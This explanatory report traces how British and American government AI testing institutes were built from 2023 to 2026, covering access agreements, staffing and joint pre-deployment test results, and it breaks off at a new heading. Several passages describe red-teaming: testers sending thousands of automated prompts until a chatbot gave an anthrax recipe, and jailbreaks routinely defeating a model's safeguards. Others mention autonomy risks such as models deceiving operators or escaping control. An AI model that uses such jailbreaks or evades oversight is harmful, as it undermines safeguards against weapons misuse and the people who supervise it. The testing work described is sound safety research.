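# How fast governments built AI testing bodies from 2023 to 2026, compared with earlier agencies

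## What government AI testing bodies do and how their growth can be timed

Government AI testing bodies examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes in November 2023. The European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India have since set up bodies with similar tasks. These bodies focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

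Before 2023, most AI testing took place inside the companies that built the models, and outsiders could not verify the results. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) gave this as one reason for creating a British institute. It added that some tests touch on national security and require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The institute the department founded (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

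### Access, tests and reports

The work starts with access, the ability to run a model and study its behaviour. Testers usually get it through an access agreement, an arrangement by which a developer lets a government body test its models, in most cases voluntarily. In May 2026, for example, the US testing unit signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release and for other research, as its parent agency announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The unit was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI; since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI.)

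Testers' access to models varies in depth. The shallowest is through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send a model questions and receive answers. Deeper access can include the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or a copy of the model without its usual refusals. Such a copy lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

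Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public, while the developer can still fix a fault or delay the release. No testing body evaluates every model. The AI Safety Institute (2024) acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models, so it chose them by estimated risk, considering how much computing power was used to train each model and how widely available it would be.

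An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. UK AISI listed four main techniques in February 2024, the quickest of which is an automated set of questions. AISI researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A newer American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed by Scale AI with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that roughly 30 frontier models got about half the answers right, and the best models about two thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

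Red-teaming, in which specialists try to break a model's safeguards as an attacker would, is more laborious. For The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for help making anthrax. The chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe.

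Human uplift studies measure the difference between what people achieve with a model's help and what they achieve with existing tools such as a search engine. Researchers run them because a good score on a biology quiz does not show that anybody could do harm with the answers. In agent evaluations, the fourth technique, a model plans, uses software tools and acts over many steps with little supervision. In one test, UK AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

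Testers use these techniques in a few areas of risk: cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, autonomy (a model's ability to copy itself, deceive its operators or otherwise escape control) and the strength of safeguards. UK AISI also studies effects on society, such as political persuasion. Its evaluations have no pass mark, and the institute does not certify models as safe. A tester who fails to draw out a dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough, a problem the founding policy paper acknowledged.

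Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that companies receive the test results, try to fix the problems and report back. National security agencies receive some material that the public does not. The institute also publishes evaluations and surveys, such as the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

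### Testing institutes and regulators

UK AISI has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and it takes no responsibility for the decision to release one. Regulators, by contrast, can compel companies to act. The clearest example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can perform many distinct tasks).

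Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can first demand information from a developer, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the answers are insufficient or it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, as reproduced in its online guide to the Act, the Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission sets a time limit, may ask for the weights or for the same access that the developer's employees have, and may require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

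A testing body may have such powers on paper but nobody able to run a test, or it may have skilled testers but no right to access a model. The second situation arose in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until US officials had tested them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

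Critics saw this weakness early. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. The British government at the time held that regulating too early or too broadly could damage innovation in such a fast-moving field. Voluntary access also appeals to governments that want to move quickly, because it can begin before a parliament has passed a law.

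### The Bletchley Park pledge

The voluntary approach dates from the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute on 1 November, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The British institute opened the next day.

On the first day, 28 countries, including China, signed a general declaration on the risks of AI. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, made the testing pledge. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists the industry participants as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. These ten names arguably represent nine companies, since Google owns DeepMind, and the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian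 Hogarth, later used the figure nine.

The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for testing. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that frontier models developed in their countries receive outside evaluations. They planned to build public testing capability and, where they could do so safely, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. UK AISI's first task was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

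The agreement was not legally binding, as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported. Its wording reflects this, using the verbs "recognised", "acknowledged" and "plan" for the participants. They set no deadline for handing over a model and no minimum level of access. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak nevertheless presented the agreement as historic in the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In the same release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

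Within months, observers disagreed about whether the companies were keeping their word. The AI Safety Newsletter cited a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before release. It also quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) was more positive, describing "real engagement from the leading companies" without naming them. Outsiders had little way to tell which account was accurate.

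### What to time, and from when

These bodies need to grow quickly because the models they test keep changing. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Test results for one model may not hold for the next, and an institute that takes three years to recruit its testers will have missed several generations of models.

Public bodies usually take years to build because legislators have to grant money and powers, and officials have to recruit, consult and write procedures. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the Commission issued its detailed rules on access 25 months later. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened draft guidance on uplift evaluations to public comment for 90 days, about four times the gap between those two Anthropic releases. Slow procedure gives companies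 legal certainty and critics a chance to find mistakes. But Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

Eight milestones make it possible to compare how quickly different bodies grew.

| Milestone | What counts |
|---|---|
| Announcement | A government publicly commits itself to creating the body |
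| Start of operations | The first leader or team begins work |
| First technical hire | The first researcher or engineer from outside the founding staff takes up a post |
| 30 technical staff | Thirty people who build or run evaluations are in post, leaving out policy and support staff |
| First access agreement | A developer and the body settle terms for testing |
| First pre-deployment test | The body evaluates a model that the public cannot yet use |
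| First published evaluation | The body releases results for at least one model |
| First decision visibly changed by a test | A developer or government openly links a repair, delay, restriction or rule to a result |

A milestone interval is the time from an announcement or start date to one of the later events. Thirty staff is a round number, but it has some basis because UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers when it published its first evaluation, which covered cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards.

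Promises of access to AI models are easy to confuse with the start of testing. In June 2023 Sunak said that three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody yet knew what the companies had promised to share. The Bletchley pledge followed in November. In February 2024, more than seven months after the first promise, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that pre-deployment testing had begun.

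Secrecy makes other dates uncertain. When a parliamentary question in January 2026 asked which companies had given UK AISI early access to their newest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test. A public statement therefore often shows only that a test had happened by the date of the statement. The last milestone is the hardest to establish, because companies can repair faults without announcing it and a repair that follows a test may have had another cause.

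The choice of starting date can change how fast a testing body appears to have grown, even when every other date is certain. In a hypothetical case, a minister announces an AI testing unit on 1 January. Its director starts on 1 April with ten engineers who transfer from the national statistics office. By 1 September the unit has hired 12 more engineers, and on that day the minister relaunches it as an institute under a new name. Another eight engineers join during the autumn, bringing the technical staff to 30 on 1 December. The institute reached that size 11 months after the announcement, eight months after it started work, and three months after the relaunch. All three figures are correct, but the shortest is misleading because only eight of the 30 engineers joined after the relaunch.

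Inherited staff also distort the hiring rate. The unit recruited 20 people in eight months, or 2.5 a month. Dividing all 30 staff by eight gives 3.75 a month, but this treats the ten engineers transferred from the statistics office as new hires. Transfers are a legitimate way to gain time, but they should be counted separately because they show how fast a government can move the experts it already has, rather than how fast it can attract others.

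UK AISI raises both difficulties. The government announced its predecessor, a taskforce, in April 2023, and Hogarth joined in June. In November the taskforce became the institute, with the existing researchers as its "initial core". Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the organisation had been operating for almost eight months, which puts its start in June 2023. But the institute later counted its first year from the November summit, and in another post it said it began building its team that month. Its first six months could therefore have ended in December 2023 or May 2024.

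## United Kingdom: from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after a common term for large, general-purpose AI models. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023 and modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ian Hogarth chaired it under all four names, so it makes sense to treat its growth as continuous.

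### The first eleven weeks

The taskforce had funding before it had staff. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years of experience in the field. Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring for the taskforce in July.

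By 7 September, 11 weeks after starting work, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that it had recruited people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit and university research groups. Some of its best-known researchers kept other jobs or joined for a limited time. Yarin Gal became research director but remained a professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge agreed to help plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit.

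The taskforce also relied on outsiders for part of its early capacity. One partner was ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, which had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, another non-profit, joined temporarily to develop tests of AI's social effects, and Downing Street's data science team helped with computing power. These arrangements helped the taskforce to have demonstrations ready for the summit less than five months after Hogarth's arrival. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partner organisations.

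Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government". The description fitted its pace and hiring better than its legal form. The taskforce had no founding statute and remained part of DSIT, whose most senior official was accountable for its spending. The usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules applied to it.

Its closeness to the prime minister was more unusual. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. The advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Few new units of a dozen or so people have such backing, and it probably made working with the rest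 of Whitehall easier. Hogarth still hinted at obstacles in his May 2024 report, leaving readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

### Counting years of experience

In its first months the organisation measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI, which Hogarth called its core performance indicator. The total rose from Rajkumar's three years in June 2023 to more than 50 in September, 150 around the time of the summit and 168 in January 2024.

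This measure captured expertise that a plain headcount would have missed. Few people outside the leading companies knew how to build or probe the most advanced models, and a dozen new graduates could not replace one person who did. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might hire some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024.

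But the total does not show how many people did the work. Six veterans with ten years each and 30 researchers with two years each both add up to 60 years, although the larger team can run far more tests at once. The total also does not distinguish a full-time employee from a professor who works part of the week, or experience in training models from experience in testing whether they could help to make a weapon.

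The total can also grow without any hiring. If the institute counted the time its researchers spent working there, a team of 23 added almost two years to the total every month. From November to January, this could account for four to six of the 18 additional years.

Growth slowed sharply after the summit. The taskforce had added about 100 years of experience in the roughly seven weeks before it, and the institute added 18 in the roughly three months after. Departures explain some of the slowdown, because the total falls by many years when a senior person leaves. Krueger returned to academia after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, stepped back from that role to continue her other projects.

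The summit is another likely cause. It gave the taskforce a fixed deadline and academics a reason to help for a few months, and both disappeared in November. Hogarth wrote that the institute had used the following period to "consolidate and strengthen the team" around a core programme of research and engineering. That fits a deliberate shift towards less experienced permanent staff, but it also fits difficulty in recruiting. The total doesn't show which explanation is right, because it combines arrivals, departures and the passage of time.

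In September 2023 the taskforce planned to expand by "another order of magnitude", which would have meant more than 500 years of experience. The institute had about a third of that the following January. By May, Hogarth was reporting the number of technical researchers instead.

### From 23 researchers to more than 100

The number of technical staff kept rising after the summit, even as the experience total levelled off.

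| Date | Technical staff | Combined frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| 7 September 2023 | – | over 50 years |
| Around the November 2023 summit | – | 150 years |
| January to 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| 20 May 2024 | over 30 | – |
| August 2025 | about 90 (unconfirmed) | – |
| Financial year to March 2026 | over 100 | – |

The institute therefore had 30 technical staff within 13 months of the April 2023 announcement and within 11 months of Hogarth's arrival. It reached that number less than seven months after the summit, but counting from the summit leaves out the taskforce's earlier work.

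In February 2024 Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the institute met it. The institute added at least seven researchers in the three and a half months to May, and at that pace it would have had about 45 by the end of December. Hiring must have accelerated later, because DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff in its accounts for the year to March 2026. If the team had grown steadily from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in March 2026, it would have had about 53 people at the end of 2024, just inside the target range. If most of the acceleration came in 2025, the institute missed the target and reached that size later.

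UK AISI grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" during the two years a strategist worked there, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced her hiring in 2026. Only some of the staff are technical. An unconfirmed count for August 2025 puts them at about 90 out of some 250 people. The rest work on policy, strategy and operations. Some of these jobs are essential to testing, since somebody has to negotiate access and brief ministers, but comparing one institute's total staff with only the researchers at another country's institute can be badly misleading.

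Published figures make this mistake easy. In a 2026 article that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat ran in Arabic, the New York Times reporters Satariano and Mozur wrote that the institute had about 100 employees. That is close to the official number of technical staff and well below the "hundreds" in the foundation's announcement, so it probably excludes the support teams.

### The dispute over model access in 2024

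Companies promised the taskforce access to their models before it had a team that could make much use of it. In September 2023 the taskforce claimed that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving it "deep model access", which would let its researchers do more than send questions to a finished chatbot. Five months later, Hogarth announced that the institute had started testing leading companies' models before their release.

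That spring, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had provided a model, and the institute responded in May with its claim of "real engagement". Hogarth supported the claim with one example, saying that the AI Safety Institute had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". He did not name the model or its developer. The chancellor of the exchequer had mentioned the same test in his Budget speech earlier that year.

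The two accounts may be compatible. The institute could truthfully have said that pre-deployment testing had begun if it had tested just one company's model, and other companies could have been in serious talks without having handed anything over. In his February report, Hogarth referred to models and companies in the plural, which fits poorly with Politico's version, but he gave no numbers that would have allowed an outsider to check.

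The first evaluation results, which the institute published on 20 May 2024, could not settle the question either, because they covered models that were already on the market. The institute had some reason to stay silent about unreleased models. A developer that expects its unreleased product to appear in a government report has a reason to withhold it, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the silence also left outsiders unable to tell which companies were cooperating. Named models entered the public record only at the end of 2024, through joint tests with the US institute.

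Access became more regular over the next two years. According to DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, the institute had agreements with "the major frontier developers". In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, listed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications (Beaumont, 2025). He also listed memoranda of understanding between the government and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with the institute.

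Beaumont said developers cooperated because they value rigorous, reproducible evaluations. This is probably partly true, since the companies get free work from specialists who are hard to hire. But the institute also has a reason to avoid offending them, because it cannot compel them to return. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

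### Inspect, published tests and the Trends Report

The May 2024 results came from an exercise the institute had run the month before. Some models could supply knowledge with both harmful and useful applications, but they struggled in other areas. The clearest finding was that even basic "jailbreaks" could defeat the models' safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording or structuring a request so that a model gives an answer it would normally refuse.

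At about the same time, the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, for anyone to use for free. A test in Inspect combines a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a method of scoring the results. Testers can change one part and keep the others, for example by running the same cyber tasks on a new model or by giving an old model better tools. A team that already has a working test can therefore apply it to the next model within days instead of writing new software.

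Inspect also let a small institute influence tests it did not run. By the end of 2025, according to Beaumont, governments, companies and academics worldwide were using Inspect and its companion tools. InspectCyber supports tests of hacking ability, and ControlArena is for experiments on how to keep an AI system in check when its operators do not fully trust it. In its accounts, DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point. Both claims come from the government itself, but anyone can download and examine the software, which outsiders cannot do with most of the institute's tests.

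The institute also provided the secretariat for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a research review chaired by Bengio, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The institute announced an office in San Francisco as well, so that it could recruit near the leading companies and work closely with its American counterpart.

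The institute's first broad account of its findings, the Frontier AI Trends Report, came out in December 2025, 25 months after the summit. It showed how models had changed over time. Beaumont summarised the results as rapid growth in cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering capabilities, together with improving safeguards. Tracking these changes required a team that stayed together long enough to repeat its measurements, so an institute could not have produced the report in its first months, however fast it hired.

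By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, or about one and a half models a month if the count starts with the pre-deployment tests of early 2024. DSIT gave the same "more than 30" in July 2026. The figure includes both models the institute tested before release and models that were already public, and a quick set of automated questions counts the same as weeks of work by specialists. It is therefore a better measure of the range of the institute's work than of the thoroughness of any one test.

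Two results from 2025 are more informative. In the first, the institute's researchers worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. They found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Beaumont wrote that this kind of collaboration had led to concrete fixes. This comes close to meeting the last of the eight milestones, a decision that a test visibly changed, although the institute has an interest in claiming the credit.

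The second was a study of political persuasion by AI, published in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. Outside reviewers had to accept its methods before publication, whereas most of the institute's model tests don't go through a public check of this kind.

### A new government and a narrower remit

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak, whose government had set up the institute. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, left his post that month. He had led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Hogarth stayed on as chair and Ilott as director. Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI who had become chief technology officer that spring, also stayed. The new government later renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

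On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and the use of AI to help make chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had earlier called for statutory powers, objected to excluding bias.

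The disagreement is about which harms a limited number of testers should focus on. Biased software can already damage people's lives, for instance by ranking job applicants unfairly, while an AI-assisted biological attack has yet to happen but could kill many people. The government could also argue that other regulators can deal with discrimination, whereas hardly anyone else in Britain could test an unreleased model's ability to answer questions about pathogens. But the institute was also one of the few public bodies with the technical skill to examine bias in the most advanced models.

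The institute's research programme changed less than the new name suggests. In February 2024 it planned to test for misuse, effects on society, autonomy and weak safeguards. In 2026 it still listed all of these in some form, including AI's influence on people's views. It had added research on alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how to supervise systems that may not behave as intended). These are classic AI safety subjects and have little to do with security in the narrow sense of protection from criminals and hostile states.

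The suspicion that safety was losing ground nevertheless returned in autumn 2025, when the government appointed Beaumont, then chief AI officer at GCHQ, as interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the choice as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. The appointment shows how close the institute had moved to the intelligence services, but its advisory board had included the head of GCHQ from the beginning.

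Beaumont replaced Ilott, the institute's founding director, who had become DSIT's interim director general for AI in August. Ilott's new job included responsibility for the institute, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Leung became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser the same month and remained the institute's chief technology officer, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

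### Reorganisation, money and influence in 2026

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and immediately broke up DSIT, the department that had housed the institute since its beginnings. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, and a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office would drive overall AI strategy. This taskforce is separate from the institute, which began as the Foundation Model Taskforce.

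In principle the move brought the institute closer to power. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that Hogarth was uneasy about the upheaval and warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI who had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". Downing Street replied that technology belonged at the heart of economic policy, not in a department of its own. Hogarth's concern is especially relevant to the institute because its researchers can easily find work elsewhere, but it is too early to know whether many have left. On 30 November the institute's website still placed it in DSIT.

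The leadership changed again in August. De Zoete returned as director, two years after leaving Downing Street, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Both were involved at the start. Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, records that he was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams.

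Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime ministerial adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would remain as vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The institute therefore lost its senior technical manager and its most direct link to the prime minister about ten weeks after the reorganisation, although she continued to advise it.

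The institute's funding has been steadier than its leadership. In mid-2026 it had £66 million a year and priority access to the government's AI supercomputers. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government had promised it another £120 million ahead of the Budget of 28 October. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, listed the money as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security. techUK had asked for more funding for the institute. The effect on the annual budget depends on how long the money has to last. If spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%.

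Satariano and Mozur wrote that the institute had £360 million in government support, against about $10 million for its American counterpart that year. The two figures are not comparable, because the institute's annual budget was £66 million and the £360 million must therefore cover several years. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) offered a fairer comparison, putting the American unit's annual allocation at about one eighth of the British institute's budget.

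The best evidence that the institute still had the prime minister's attention is a letter from its directors, dated 29 November, which Downing Street published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, much closer in recent months. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

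Burnham read the institute's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on the day of publication. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham used the warning to argue for an international agreement on AI. He hopes to secure it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His principles for the agreement include independent verification of how companies develop AI, which would go well beyond the voluntary tests the institute runs today.

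## United States: the AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI

The American testing unit began without the £100 million fund, the inherited team of frontier AI researchers or the direct access to the head of government that its British counterpart had. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it twice, as CAISI in June 2025 and as CAISSI in autumn 2026.

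### A new institute in an old agency

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST, the department's measurement and standards agency. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the institute was to help Commerce carry out its part of the order. According to the Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would mainly evaluate the most advanced models, but would also help develop standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give outside researchers places to run tests. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination among the institute's tasks.

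The institute had no director for its first 14 weeks. On 7 February 2024 Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser to Biden, as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, 2024). Tabassi was already NIST's chief AI adviser, so her appointment did not bring a new expert into the agency.

Paul Christiano, the institute's first prominent outside researcher, became head of AI safety in April, five and a half months after the institute was announced. He had led work on model alignment at OpenAI and sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* also named four other leaders: a chief vision officer, an acting chief operating officer, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement. With Kelly and Tabassi, the leadership team had seven members. The April announcement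 did not mention the engineers who would run the tests.

In May, as the second international AI summit opened in Seoul, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for the institute and proposed a global network of similar bodies. The Department of Commerce said in its announcement that the institute already had a base in the San Francisco area, near the leading AI companies.

### The agreements of August 2024

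The institute signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024, almost ten months after it was announced. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding provided for access to major new models before and after public release. The institute would also do research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with UK AISI.

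Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement did not specify a minimum testing period or how deep the access would be. It did name the companies that had agreed to take part, whereas in Britain outsiders could not tell which companies were cooperating.

The American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, less than eight weeks after the signing. They published their findings on 19 November, just over a year after Commerce announced the American institute. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two had never before shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests. A second report, on OpenAI's o1 model, came out on 18 December, 13 days after the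 model's release.

### What the joint tests found

Each institute ran its own tests, partly with questions it did not make public, and the two then combined their findings in joint reports. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet report covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 report did not cover safeguards.

The testers used automatically graded questions and agent tasks, and scientific experts watched the models work. The institutes also gave the same tests to older or competing models. The table compares each new model with the best of these reference models.

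| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

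On the machine-learning test, 0% means that the AI agent made no improvement and 100% means that it matched the best improvement by humans.

Some of the differences are tiny. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American cyber challenges, and the best reference model solved 14. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that small gaps might fall within the margin of error. o1 showed the clearest advance. It solved 18 of the same challenges, including every one that any reference model had solved and three cryptography problems that none of them had solved.

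In its biology tests, the American institute asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and in most cases the model scored well below human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, which analyse biological data such as DNA sequences, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'. Testing the model alone would have underestimated what a skilled user could do with it. UK AISI also tested biology but kept its results private.

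Both institutes got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of the American tests, and the British team "routinely" succeeded with a mix of public and private methods. The institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that a developer may have further protections around a model.

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. NIST's December report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, cautioned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. A government that tests a model before release can therefore miss some of what the public version can do.

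The scores in the two reports are also inconsistent. The reference models for o1 included the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 57% on the machine-learning test in November, yet the best reference score on that test in December was 49%. On the British cyber tasks, the same group of reference models had a top score of 36% in November and 46% in December. The institutes had presumably repeated the tests, perhaps with different agent designs or settings. The scores can be compared within each report, but they don't reliably show a trend from one report to the next.

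Both developers confirmed that the tests took place. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned them briefly, and OpenAI stated in its safety report on o1 that it had not included the institutes' results. The institutes shared their findings with the companies before release, but neither report identified a fix or delay that followed. The tests therefore count as the first pre-deployment evaluations in the American timetable, but they do not show that testing changed a decision.

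### Expertise from other agencies

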